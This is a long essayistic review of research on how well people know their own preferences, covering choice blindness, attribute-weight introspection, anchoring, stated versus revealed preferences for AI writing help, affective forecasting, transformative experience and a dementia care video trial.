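Participants often failed to notice that they had been given the wrong face, and explained why they had chosen it. Johansson and colleagues called this effect *choice blindness*. According to the British Psychological Society, these explanations were no less emotional, detailed or confident than explanations of real choices. Johansson told the Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the exchange but were too embarrassed to mention it.

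Someone who explains their choice by praising a face they rejected cannot be giving the reason for their original choice. The similarity between these explanations and the ones people give for choices they did make is more worrying. If people explain a choice they never made as fluently as one they did make, then an explanation's fluency and confidence are not signs that it is true. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought had been cited constantly but had not led to a programme of experiments.

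The exchange does not show that anyone was wrong about which face they preferred, because participants picked the face that attracted them more at that moment, before the trick. They may have missed the exchange because they remembered strangers' faces poorly or because their preference was too slight to be worth remembering. The woman choosing between two flats, by contrast, would notice if the agent handed her the keys to the wrong one.

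But mistakes about what one has chosen can affect later preferences. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that when an incorrect action led people to an outcome they had wanted, they very confidently rejected it. These mistaken rejections changed what they preferred later. Such a person could report their new preference accurately without knowing that it began with a mistake about an old one.

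### Knowing what counted in a choice

People in these experiments had little reason to look out for the position of a stocking or a swapped photograph. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary influences in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, using a table that listed nine attributes of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers had told them to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report on it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and how well descriptions of three common shortcuts matched what they had done. The researchers then used the 100 choices to estimate how much weight each person had really given each attribute and which shortcuts they had used.

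An example with two attributes shows why both parts of the report matter. Suppose a person gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home A has 2,000 square feet, halfway between the smallest and largest homes on offer, so its size scores 0.5, and its kitchen is the worst possible and scores 0. Home B has 1,600 square feet, which scores 0.3, and the best possible kitchen, which scores 1. If the person multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, the totals are:

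- Home A: (0.75 × 0.5) + (0.20 × 0) = 0.375
- Home B: (0.75 × 0.3) + (0.20 × 1) = 0.425

The person chooses B. One of the shortcuts is to note only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Home A then gets the full 0.75 for size and B gets 0.20 for its kitchen, so the person would choose A. Choosing by size alone also leads to A. The third shortcut, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all, leads to B. Someone could therefore know their weights perfectly and still misdescribe how they reached their decision.

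The participants knew their weights well. The average correlation between reported weights and the researchers' estimates was 0.80 in the first study of homes and 0.86 in the second, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a third study, people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen, and the correlation was 0.57. About half the participants in the studies of homes seem to have relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their method, with between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reporting whether they had used each of the three shortcuts, compared with about 17 per cent by chance.

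Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett's comparison with outsiders. They showed 421 other people all the choices a participant had made and paid them according to how accurately they reported that participant's weights and method. These outsiders had much more information than those in Nisbett and Bellows's study, who had only a general description, and the original participants were not paid for accuracy. The participants were still more accurate, with an average correlation 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. The five studies included 1,144 people. The result is strong evidence against the view that people know no more about what influenced their choices than a well-informed observer does.

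It is less clear whether the participants' advantage came from introspection. A participant might instead have inferred "I'm the sort of person who would hate a small home" from memories that no outsider had. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but the researchers accept that they have not ruled it out. The source of the advantage hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether to believe a report.

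The results surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues described the first studies to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. The average prediction among senior academics was 0.32.

Some participants were almost perfectly accurate and others did worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured explained the difference, including participants' ratings of their own self-insight. This modestly supports premise 4, because if a feeling of self-insight is not associated with accurate reports about one's present choices, it is unlikely to show when a present preference would survive reflection.

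The high correlations also depended on the task, which gave people a table of nine named attributes and so showed them which influences to consider. A person looking for a flat has no such table, and a table of the flats' attributes would leave out influences such as the order of the viewings. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that influences may be harder to notice when nobody has listed them. Their estimates of the "real" weights also assume that people weighed the attributes the same way in all 100 choices, so people who changed their approach would look less accurate than they were.

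Farber (2026), in a student thesis on food choice, found much lower accuracy. Only 12.9 per cent of 471 participants correctly named the attribute estimated to have mattered most in their choices, compared with the roughly 11 per cent expected from guessing at random among nine attributes. But each participant made only 27 choices, and Morris and colleagues had found from simulations that they needed about 100 to estimate one person's weights reliably. Some participants may therefore have been right about themselves but counted as wrong because the estimates were inaccurate. People might also know less about how they choose food, where habit and appetite play a larger part.

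The studies' findings agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would correctly report an influence that was noticeable and plausible, and a home's size in a table is both. But they were wrong to expect outsiders to do equally well.

### How strongly a person prefers it

Economists often measure the strength of a preference by the most that a person would pay. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments on how an arbitrary number affects such valuations. In some of them, the number came from the person's US social security number. The arbitrary number strongly influenced the first value people gave to a familiar product or a simple pleasant or unpleasant experience. Their later valuations were consistent with one another, and clear differences in quality or quantity produced matching differences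 in value.

Two men with the same taste in wine could name very different prices for it if one had just been thinking about a low number and the other about a high one. The first might say he would pay £8 for an ordinary bottle and £12 for a fine one, while the second might say £20 and £30. Each man would pay 50% more for the fine wine, so someone who questioned either of them alone would find nothing wrong with his answers. Ariely and colleagues call this orderliness an illusion, because it makes the values look as if they came from stable preferences.

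An arbitrary number can therefore change one ranking without changing another. Both men prefer the fine wine to the ordinary wine, but if the fine wine costs £15, the first prefers to keep the money and the second prefers the bottle. Any choice that involves giving something up depends on how strongly a person wants what they would get, so someone who misjudges how strongly they want it can easily misjudge which option they prefer.

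Ariely and colleagues found that experience with a product did not weaken the effect, that markets did not necessarily reduce it, and that it was not confined to valuations in cash. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes the proposed explanation. Almost anything can influence a person's first decision about what a thing is worth to them, but the value is then "imprinted" and later decisions follow from it. If so, a person who gives the same answer every time may only be repeating an arbitrary first answer, so their consistency does not show that the answer was well founded.

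In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, named after the boy in Mark Twain's novel who persuades his friends that whitewashing a fence is a treat, the same researchers go further. They suggest that it may not be obvious to people whether even a familiar activity is pleasant or unpleasant for them. The arbitrariness would then extend from how much people like something to whether they like it at all. Six experiments with products and brief experiences can't establish that for preferences in general, or show how far an arbitrary number would affect a decision someone has considered for months, such as which flat to buy.

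The man who says £8 may be accurately reporting what he would pay now, but his preference was partly shaped by a number he would regard as irrelevant. If he found out, he would have a reason to distrust the £8 figure but no obvious way to correct it, since he has never valued wine without some influence. On reflection, he might learn only that a fine bottle is worth more to him than an ordinary one.

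### Stated priorities and actual choices

Two studies from 2026 compared what people said mattered to them with what they then chose or rewarded. Both concern AI systems that write text, which suit this research because people can judge many examples quickly.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people who handle email at work when they would like an AI system to draft a message for them. Each participant compared 15 pairs of scenarios, drawn from a set of 16 that varied in how urgent the email was, how much effort it would take to write, how important the other person was and whether the email was routine. Participants then ranked these four factors by importance. Urgency came first, with an average rank of 2.06, but it had almost no correlation with how strongly people favoured a scenario in the comparisons.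 Effort had a correlation of about 0.60.

Lai and colleagues describe this as a complete inversion of people's stated preferences. That is an exaggeration, because effort had an average rank of 2.18, very close behind urgency. The correlations also depend on only 16 scenarios, and urgency may have mattered in a way they don't show. Participants favoured help with urgent emails much more when the emails were routine than when they were unfamiliar, although the difference was not statistically significant. If urgency makes a person want help with one kind of email and avoid it with another, the two effects can cancel out in the average, even though the person is right to say that urgency matters.

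The researchers also tested how well people's stated priorities predicted their choices. A rule based on the stated rankings predicted 57.7 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for a rule that gave the four factors equal weight and 61.3 per cent for a rule based on the choices themselves. Using the stated rankings therefore did not improve on equal weights, but none of the three rules predicted the choices well.

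People mentioned urgency in 20 per cent of the reasons they gave while choosing and in 66 per cent of their reflections afterwards. This looks like an example of Nisbett and Wilson's prediction that explanations would become more stereotyped as time passed. However, the reflections covered nearly three topics each on average and the reasons given at the time covered only one, so some of the increase may come from people having said more.

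*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a working paper by Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), uses a public dataset in which 1,396 people first rated the importance of seven qualities in an AI system's answers, such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety. The participants then held several conversations and rated 29,347 answers from 21 systems. Up to four systems answered the same opening message, so the researchers could see which features people rated more highly when everything else about the conversation was the same.

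Whether people's priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured the qualities. When the researchers used features that a computer could calculate from an answer's text, people who gave a quality high priority did not favour answers that had more of it. The researchers then used other participants' opinions of which systems were strong in each quality, and people did favour answers from systems considered strong in the qualities they cared about. Someone who says they value creativity may be telling the truth about how an answer strikes them, and a computer's measure of creativity may be a poor guide to that.

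Features that the survey did not mention, including length, formatting and the wording of refusals, were linked to people's ratings at least as strongly as the text measures of the seven qualities. Participants had some insight into these features when they described them in concrete terms. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. Scores for their general priorities, such as how much they cared about helpfulness, did not predict how much weight they gave length.

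These results suggest caution in calling a mismatch between what people say and what they choose a failure of self-knowledge. The woman who says she chose a flat for its light may be wrong if "light" means window area but right if it means how bright the rooms seemed to her. Chen and colleagues could not test this very well for individuals, since half the participants had six conversations or fewer, and the data come from late 2023, when AI systems wrote rather differently. Information about a particular person improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better model of what people in general prefer.

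None of these studies found people misreporting which of two emails they wanted help with or which answer they preferred. The researchers treated those choices and ratings as the standard and checked people's general statements against them. Rankings of two particular outcomes may well be among people's most accurate reports, but the evidence for this is partly that no errors have been found, and researchers have little else to check these rankings against.

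### What an accurate report leaves open

Suppose the person choosing between Home A and Home B reports everything correctly. They slightly prefer B, and they give size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. This is valuable information about their extrapolated preference because it shows how they would respond to certain facts. If a surveyor found that B's excellent kitchen was unusable, the kitchen's score would drop from 1 to 0, B's total would fall from 0.425 to 0.225, and they would prefer A. They could work this out before the surveyor arrived, but they can't learn from their weights what the surveyor will find.

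Reflection can also change the weights. B stays ahead only while the kitchen's weight is above 0.15. If the person noticed that they hardly ever cook, the weight might fall to 0.10, and they would prefer A without learning anything new about either home. An accurate report that the weight is 0.20 today doesn't mean it would stay there. People also remember their own changes of opinion poorly, which may lead them to expect too little change.

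A mistake about the reason for a preference does not show that the preference would change on reflection. A man may say that he likes a café for its coffee when he really likes it because it resembles his grandmother's kitchen. If he found this out, he might like the café even more. A shopper who gave a false reason for preferring a pair of stockings, and then learned that she had preferred it because it was on the right, would probably lose interest in it. Both gave a false reason, so whether their preferences would change depends on what they would think of the true cause. Introspection can help them work that out only after someone has told them what the cause is.

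People sometimes report how much something matters to them without ever having lived with it. Someone who has always rented on quiet streets can report accurately that traffic noise matters little to them, because it has mattered little in their choices so far. Until they have spent a night above a busy road, they can judge how much it would matter only from what other people say and how they feel when they imagine it.

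## Imagined reactions as evidence

A woman who has always lived on quiet streets is thinking of renting a flat above a busy road. She pictures herself lying awake while lorries go past, and feels dread. Her dread is a good guide to what she would prefer on reflection only if it matches how much she would dislike living with the noise, and if that dislike indicates which flat she would choose if she knew more and had thought longer. Either condition can fail. She might stop noticing the lorries after a fortnight, or she might hate them for years and still prefer the flat because it is near her mother's.

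Nobody would expect Fred to find the fact he lacked about boxes by introspection. The fact the woman lacks is about herself, so it is more tempting to think she can find it by picturing the flat and noticing how she feels.

### Predicting one's own feelings

An *affective forecast* is a prediction of how one will feel if an outcome occurs. People are good at predicting whether they will feel good or bad. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), a review of the research, finds no notable errors in these predictions. They more often misjudge how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last, and the best-known mistakes are overestimates.

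In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) looked for such overestimates in six studies. One study was about tenure, the permanent post that an American university grants or refuses an assistant professor after some years. They wrote to assistant professors in the liberal arts departments of the University of Texas at Austin, except psychologists and anyone due for a decision that year. They also wrote to the people the college had considered for tenure in the previous ten years. Those who replied were 33 current assistant professors, 47 people who had received tenure and 20 who had not. Everyone rated their general happiness from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy), and the current assistant professors also predicted how happy they would be at various times after either decision.

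| Decision and time since | Average happiness predicted | Average happiness reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure granted, up to 5 years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Tenure refused, up to 5 years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure granted, 6 to 10 years | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Tenure refused, 6 to 10 years | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected the tenure decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points over the first five years. The difference between people who had received tenure and people who had not was about half a point, too small to be statistically significant. Predictions for the later years were roughly right, so the assistant professors knew they would recover from a refusal, but they expected recovery to take longer than it seems to have taken others.

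Only seven people in the study had been refused tenure in the past five years, so their average is imprecise. The study also compared one group's predictions with a different group's reports of how they felt. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the assistant professors who most dreaded a refusal may have worked hardest to avoid one, which would leave mostly people who cared less in the refused group.

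Their study of the 1994 Texas governor's election avoided this problem by questioning the same people twice. The researchers interviewed 57 voters at a polling station and reached 25 of them again a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had rated their happiness at 5.00 and expected a defeat to reduce it to 4.07, but a month after the defeat they rated it at 5.33. This group was also small, but its members too had expected to be less happy than they turned out to be.

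In another of the studies, students who had never been through a break-up expected to be much less happy two months after one than students whose relationships had recently ended actually were. But single students predicted quite accurately how happy they would be in a relationship. Across the three studies, people consistently overestimated the effect of bad events but hardly overestimated the effect of good ones.

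One cause of overestimation is *focalism*, the tendency to think about the event and forget everything else that will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine how they will feel after a big win without considering their deadlines at work. Another cause is that people fail to foresee how they will cope. Gilbert and colleagues use the name "psychological immune system" for the ways people make bad news bearable, such as deciding that a former fiancé was never right for them. These work best when people don't notice using them, so people tend to leave them out of their predictions.

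The researchers tested this explanation in the laboratory. In one experiment, they told some students that they had the worst of three personality types, and that this verdict came from either a computer program or a team of highly skilled clinicians. A student can dismiss a computer's verdict more easily than the judgment of several experts. Other students only imagined getting the news and predicted how they would feel. In this and two similar experiments, people predicted they would feel about the same whether or not the bad news would be easy to explain away.

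This supports premise 4, because people who attended only to their imagined distress could not tell when it would be a poor guide. They can do better by thinking about what else they will be doing. When researchers asked football fans to fill in a diary with their plans for the days after a match, the fans predicted less extreme reactions to the result, though they still overestimated them. Making these plans did not require the fans to examine their feelings about the match more closely.

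### Whether the questions misled people

Researchers usually ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suspected that people misunderstand the first question. Someone who has just imagined losing an election may think the researcher wants to know how they will feel about the loss. If so, researchers have been comparing people's predicted feelings about the event with their reported happiness in general.

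Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students before and after the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, the students predicted how happy they would be if Barack Obama won, on a scale from 1 to 9. Some questions asked about happiness in general and others about happiness with the result, but the wording made almost no difference to the predictions. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, gave an average of about 3 either way. In the days after Obama's victory, McCain supporters asked about their happiness in general reported being far happier than they had predicted. Those asked how happy they were about Obama's election were almost exactly as unhappy as they had expected. Among all the students, predictions correlated with later reports at 0.89 for feelings about the result and 0.30 for happiness in general.

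The researchers then asked other students how they had understood the question about happiness in general. At least three-quarters said they had taken it to mean how they would feel about the election. These students had predicted stronger feelings than those who understood the question correctly.

In a study of exam grades, two extra questions clarified the difference between the question's meanings. Among students who did worse than expected, this reduced the average error from 1.94 points to 0.63. Misunderstanding therefore seems to explain about two-thirds of the error in that study, but some overestimation remained even after the clarification.

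Gilbert and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 1998. They argued that people who forget that they won't always be thinking about an event make a real mistake about their future, however the question is worded. This is a good reply if people understood the question, but it doesn't address those who answered a different question and may have answered it correctly.

Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 earlier studies, measuring overestimation in units close to standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. When researchers asked about happiness in general, the average was 0.80 if they had waited after the event and 0.16 if they asked straight away. When they asked about the event itself, the average was 0.37 after a wait and about zero straight away. A correction to *Accuracy and artifact* appeared later, so the exact figures need some caution.

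Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that this analysis had left out many studies that contradicted it, misclassified others and mixed together conditions designed to have opposite effects. When they corrected what they saw as mistakes, the 0.37 became 0.53 and the figure near zero became 0.50. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, replied that their critics had recoded selected studies without applying one rule to all of them. They added that even without the mixed conditions, delayed questions about happiness in general produced larger errors than the other kinds. Few studies asked about the event itself, so neither side's averages for those questions are very reliable.

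A new experiment in the 2013 reply is more informative than the argument over coding. People who had read only a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it, and their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Among others who read the whole article, those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which was not significantly below the prediction. The average was 3.41 for those who first answered two questions about how well written and absorbing the article was, and 2.93 for those who first watched a neutral video for two minutes. People predicted the immediate feeling fairly well but did not foresee how quickly a small distraction would weaken it.

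Tooming and Miyazono (2023), in *Affective Forecasting and Substantial Self-Knowledge*, describe a 2019 study in which students predicted how strongly they would feel about a grade more accurately than how often they would have those feelings or how much the grade would affect their mood. They also cite Doré and colleagues (2016) as evidence that people are more accurate about their feelings towards a particular event. That study used ten years of data on people's reactions to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

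How people feel about an event can differ sharply from their general mood. Levine and colleagues mention a study in which people's daily reports of how they felt were much the same a few months after the September 11 attacks as before. When asked about the attacks, the same people said they felt intensely anxious, sad and angry.

So the woman's dread may be a fairly accurate guide to how she would feel while lying awake listening to the lorries. It is a much less reliable guide to how many nights she would spend that way, or how much they would affect the rest of her life. The number of nights matters a great deal when choosing a flat. A man deciding whether to give a speech at his brother's wedding can rely on his imagination more, because he will certainly be thinking about the speech while he gives it.

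### Asking someone who has tried it

A person who has never tasted durian cannot imagine what the first taste will be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul used this example in a talk on the theme of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). A traveller in Thailand can have ripe pineapple for breakfast, which she knows she likes, or ripe durian, which she has never tasted. People have compared eating durian to eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer, but she cannot learn the taste from that description. Even chefs disagree about whether it is delicious or repulsive. Paul concludes that the traveller cannot assign a value to tasting durian, and so cannot choose her breakfast by which taste she prefers.

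Paul seems to ask for more than the traveller needs. To choose, she has to estimate how much she would like durian, and she can do this without knowing what it tastes like. Suppose she rates pineapple at 6 out of 10, and thinks that durian would be an 8 if she liked it and a 1 if she didn't. If she has liked 80 per cent of the new foods she has tried, and has nothing else to go on, she can use that figure as her chance of liking durian:

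- Durian: (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 1) = 6.6
- Pineapple: 6

She should try the durian. If she then hears that only half of the people who share her tastes enjoy it, the estimate for durian falls to (0.5 × 8) + (0.5 × 1) = 4.5, and she should have the pineapple instead. Other people's reports have changed her choice, even though she can't imagine the taste any better. *Preferences are confusing* allows for this in a footnote saying that a person might beat the simple baseline by asking people with similar preferences.

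Other people's reports can be useful even when the experience is easy to picture. In a small speed-dating experiment that Gilbert, Wilson and two others published in 2009, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a man. They were more accurate when they knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him than when they had seen his photograph and a description of him. They wrongly believed the photograph and description would be the better guide. The other woman's rating reflected how the man talked and listened, which is hard to imagine from a photograph.

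Tastes differ. Bloom and Paul's *Uncomfortable Decisions* notes that one of its two authors dislikes cheese and would be miserable if the best-reviewed restaurant in town specialised in it. But nobody is like the paper's imaginary "Perverse Man", who loves every hotel that other guests find disgusting, so a person who knows nothing else about two hotels should choose the one with the better ratings.

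People's reports are less helpful when they are unsure what they felt. Someone who has eaten durian knows at once whether they liked it. *Preferences are confusing* contrasts this with liking a job, which can take months to judge and is easy to confuse with the effects of other things. An employee may blame the job for tiredness caused by mould in their flat, or blame an unreasonable boss for a low mood caused by giving up the gym. Someone considering the same job should therefore ask several employees what their days are like, as well as whether they are happy.

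### Becoming a vampire

In Paul's main example, you have a single chance to become a vampire. It would take one painless bite, and you could never go back. You would gain strength, speed, immortality and new senses, but you would have to avoid sunlight and drink the blood of farm animals. All your friends have already done it, and they say their lives have a new meaning that they can't explain to a human.

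The choice to become a vampire is hard for two reasons. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, so Paul calls the experience *epistemically transformative*. It is also *personally transformative*, meaning it would change your point of view and what you care about most. Tasting durian for the first time is only epistemically transformative, because it teaches a person something new without changing them much.

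Paul thinks some real decisions have both features. A man deaf from birth, whose life is built around the Deaf community, may consider a cochlear implant, which would let him hear. He doesn't know what hearing is like, and it could change how he lives and what he values. Someone who has never had a child can't know what it is like to be attached to their own, and the attachment may change what they want from life.

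Paul accepts that friends and scientists can provide useful information about such choices, but she thinks it is incomplete. She particularly distrusts advice from vampires because their preferences are now "the ones vampires have". People could decide purely by statistics on how others have fared, but she believes most would find this unsatisfying because it ignores their own perspective on their future. She recommends asking instead whether one wants to discover who one will become. This question helps someone curious about life as a vampire, but it gives someone content with who they are little except a reason to refuse.

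Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, argues that Paul exaggerates how much ignorance matters. People considering parenthood lack only the knowledge of exactly how it feels. They can talk to parents, spend time with children and draw on similar experiences of their own. Friedman compares parenthood to being mauled by a shark, which she has never experienced. Paul appears to agree that a person in her position can rationally prefer not to be mauled. Friedman might find a mauling ecstatic, but nobody takes this possibility seriously. She asks why the possibility of differing from other parents should matter so much more.

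Friedman adds that feelings are only part of what matters. Someone deciding whether to have a child may also ask whether they can afford one and whether there should be more people in the world. She also doubts that a person must imagine an outcome in rich detail for their choice to be authentic. A woman who has badly wanted children for as long as she can remember is acting on her own desire, even if she pictures motherhood only vaguely.

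These objections are convincing about the lack of knowledge, and Friedman limits her argument to that. The testimony of a hundred delighted vampires is good evidence that you would be delighted too. Your inability to imagine the experience does little to weaken that evidence, just as it did little to weaken reports about durian. But the vampires' testimony is much weaker evidence that you would prefer on reflection to become a vampire, because the bite might make anyone pleased with the result, including people who had excellent reasons to refuse it. Shark attacks don't raise this problem, because survivors and everyone else agree that they are bad.

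### When a correct forecast is not enough

Suppose an assistant professor reads the tenure study, believes it, and correctly predicts that in five years she will be almost as happy without tenure as with it. She may worry less about the decision, but that doesn't make her indifferent to it. She might want tenure so that she can finish a history of Texas that will take 12 years to write, and she could be happy without tenure and still not finish the book.

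Some preferences depend very little on a forecast of how one would feel. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a mother predicting how she would feel seven years after the death of her youngest child. To predict accurately, she would have to allow for other things that would give her pleasure by then, such as watching her other child perform as a dancing banana in the school play. Even if she concluded that she would be reasonably happy, her wish for the child to live would be just as strong. People who turn down the experience machine likewise prefer a life that they expect to enjoy less.

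Other preferences depend almost entirely on the forecast. Wilson and Gilbert suggest that buyers who overestimate how much and how long they will enjoy a new car might do better to spend the money on something else. Someone who wants the car only for the pleasure of driving it will probably agree once they know how soon the pleasure will fade, but a man who wants it to drive his father to hospital will not.

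One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask, "Would I still care which happened if I knew I would feel the same either way?" A person can answer this without outside information, and the answer shows how far a mistaken forecast would undermine their preference. They might answer differently after more thought, so their answer does not settle what they would prefer on reflection.

Even if liking were all that mattered to someone, the choice might change what they liked. Bloom and Paul describe a person choosing between becoming a dentist and becoming a pianist. Each career would shape what the person cares about, so whichever they chose, they would be glad not to have chosen the other. The dentist might report more happiness, while the pianist might call a life devoted to music much more satisfying. The person could predict both reactions perfectly and still not know which career they would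 prefer. If they would be glad of either choice, being glad afterwards is no evidence that they chose the career they would have preferred on reflection.

### What getting used to an outcome shows

People who have adapted to something they dreaded often conclude that they were wrong to dread it, and sometimes they are right. If the woman refused the flat only because she expected the lorries to keep her awake, and people in the building usually sleep well after a fortnight, her refusal rested on a false belief, like that of the man who expected to find sushi disgusting.

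The Texas voters are a less straightforward case. Gilbert and colleagues asked them not only about happiness but also to rate, from 1 to 7, how good a governor each candidate would be. Before the result, Richards supporters gave her opponent, George W. Bush, an average of 2.93, and expected to give him the same rating if he won. A month after his victory, they gave him 3.60. He had not yet taken office, so they were not responding to anything he had done as governor.

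If the supporters came to think better of a man they were stuck with only because it made them feel better, their new opinion does not show that the old one was mistaken. Gilbert and colleagues compare this kind of coping to recovering from a divorce. A man may persuade himself that he never really loved the wife who left him, until a friend reminds him of the 47 love sonnets he wrote to her. Extrapolation is supposed to improve a person's reasoning, so a judgment that lasts only while the person avoids certain facts is unlikely to be their extrapolated preference.

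Some voters may have changed their minds for better reasons, such as hearing Bush speak after the campaign and finding him more moderate than his opponents had claimed. The study can't separate learning from coping. Coping also wouldn't prove that the earlier opinion was right, since people sometimes dread things out of ignorance. Wei Dai's distinction between informing people and altering them applies here, although adaptation usually involves some of both. A man who loses his job and retrains as a gardener may discover that he loves working outdoors, but he may also have lost his old ambitions because keeping them would be too painful.

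If you would still want to become a vampire after hearing exactly how it changes people's values, the happiness of friends who are already vampires would be a reason to do it. But if you would be horrified to learn that vampires stop caring about their families, it would hardly reassure you that the vampires themselves don't mind.

### Feelings as part of what a person values

Tooming and Miyazono think that later feelings reveal more about a person than this suggests. They write about what the philosopher Quassim Cassam calls *substantial self-knowledge*, such as knowing one's character or values, rather than trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that one wants more ice cream. They think that valuing something partly means being disposed to have certain feelings about it. A woman who values a friend will enjoy the friend's company and grieve if the friend dies. If her grief were slight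 or over in an hour, people would doubt that she had valued the friend. To know what they value, people therefore have to predict how they would feel in many situations they have not yet faced. Because these predictions are often wrong, Tooming and Miyazono conclude that people can easily be wrong about their own values.

Tooming and Miyazono extend the story of Katherine, who was trying to work out whether she wanted a second child. In their version, she concludes that she values having another child and gives birth to a girl. To her dismay, she feels disappointed and torn, and mutters, "That's not what I wanted". They infer that she valued having another child only superficially, or not at all. If they are right, some people who mispredict their feelings are also wrong about what they value now, and examining their present thoughts and feelings will not always correct the mistake.

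The argument is plausible for feelings that have to be just the right strength. Courage, for example, requires fearing danger neither too much nor too little, and someone who has never been in danger may easily misjudge how much they would fear it. In another of their examples, Anna is an efficient, hard-working graduate who expects to be a good administrator. She turns out to be so jealous whenever a colleague is promoted that she can't concentrate, and she leaves after a year. She could have listed her skills correctly beforehand and still not known how jealous she would be.

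The argument is less convincing for values, because valuing something rarely requires such precision. The woman who values her friend needs to know that her grief would be serious and would last a while, but not whether it would dominate her life for three months or eight. People almost always know whether an event would make them feel good or bad, and the studies by Levine and colleagues suggest that they often predict quite well how strongly they will feel about it. Tooming and Miyazono reply that people still misjudge how long feelings last. Yet they also describe the conditions for enjoying a friend's company as relatively lax, so a rough forecast may be good enough.

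The researchers in the tenure study asked former assistant professors how happy they were in general. Those who had been refused tenure recovered within a few years, but this may not show that they never valued it much. Many of them may still have felt a pang whenever they passed the old department. If valuing tenure involves a disposition to feel something about losing it, that pang is better evidence than their general mood of how much they valued it.

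Katherine's disappointment may also come from exhaustion. Tooming and Miyazono accept that someone under extreme strain can fail to have the feelings that go with a value they hold. If she grows happy once her daughter sleeps through the night, that will not prove she valued a second child all along, because by then she will have come to love this particular girl. She would learn more by asking herself, once she is rested, what she thinks of the decision, with both the bad months and her original hopes in mind.

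## What happens when people learn more and reconsider

Nobody has fully extrapolated a person's preferences, but experimenters can do a small part of it. They give people a fact, a vivid picture or more time, or point out that two of their answers conflict, and see whether the answers change. Such experiments measure how often present preferences differ from slightly better-informed ones, which premise 3 leaves open. They also test premise 4, since they can show whether people have any sign that their answers are about to change.

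A changed answer is closer to someone's extrapolated preference only if the experimenters added something that extrapolation would also add, and the person took it in without making a new mistake.

### Seeing advanced dementia

Doctors ask older people what care they would want if they developed advanced dementia, because patients who have it can rarely answer for themselves. They usually describe the condition in words. In *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia*, Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2009) tested whether people would answer differently if they also watched a video of a patient.

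The trial included 200 people aged 65 or over at four clinics in the Boston area. Interviewers read all of them a description of an incurable illness that leaves people unable to make themselves understood, walk without help or feed themselves. Then 94 of them, chosen at random, watched a two-minute film of a woman with the illness. In the film, she did not respond when people tried to talk to her, and someone pushed her in a wheelchair and fed her puréed food.

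Everyone then chose between three kinds of care. Life-prolonging care included resuscitation and intensive care. Limited care included hospital admission and antibiotics, but not resuscitation or intensive care. Comfort care was only for relieving symptoms. Six weeks later, the researchers asked the same question by telephone, reaching 89 per cent of each group.

| Answer | Description only | Description and film |
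|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 64% | 86% |
| Limited care | 19% | 9% |
| Life-prolonging care | 14% | 4% |
| Uncertain | 3% | 1% |
| Changed their answer within six weeks | 29% | 6% |

Nobody in the trial chose both before and after seeing the film, but viewers were selected at random, so the listeners' answers indicate what the viewers would have chosen without it. On that basis, the film raised the share choosing comfort care by 22 percentage points, which means at least 22% of viewers answered differently because of it.

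The film may have worked partly by teaching people facts. Afterwards, viewers answered an average of 4.5 out of five true-or-false questions about dementia correctly, compared with 3.8 for listeners. But the film's soundtrack repeated the description, so viewers heard it twice. The study had no third group that heard the description twice and saw nothing, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the pictures.

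Part of the difference in stability arises because most viewers chose comfort care on the first day. If people had answered at random both times, in the same proportions as on that day, about 53 per cent of listeners would have changed their answer but only 25 per cent of viewers. Volandes and colleagues also used a measure of agreement that allows for this, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Listeners scored 0.35 and viewers 0.79, so the viewers' answers were more stable even allowing for chance. One weakness is that the interviewers knew who had seen the film, and the researcher who made it also carried out the telephone interviews.

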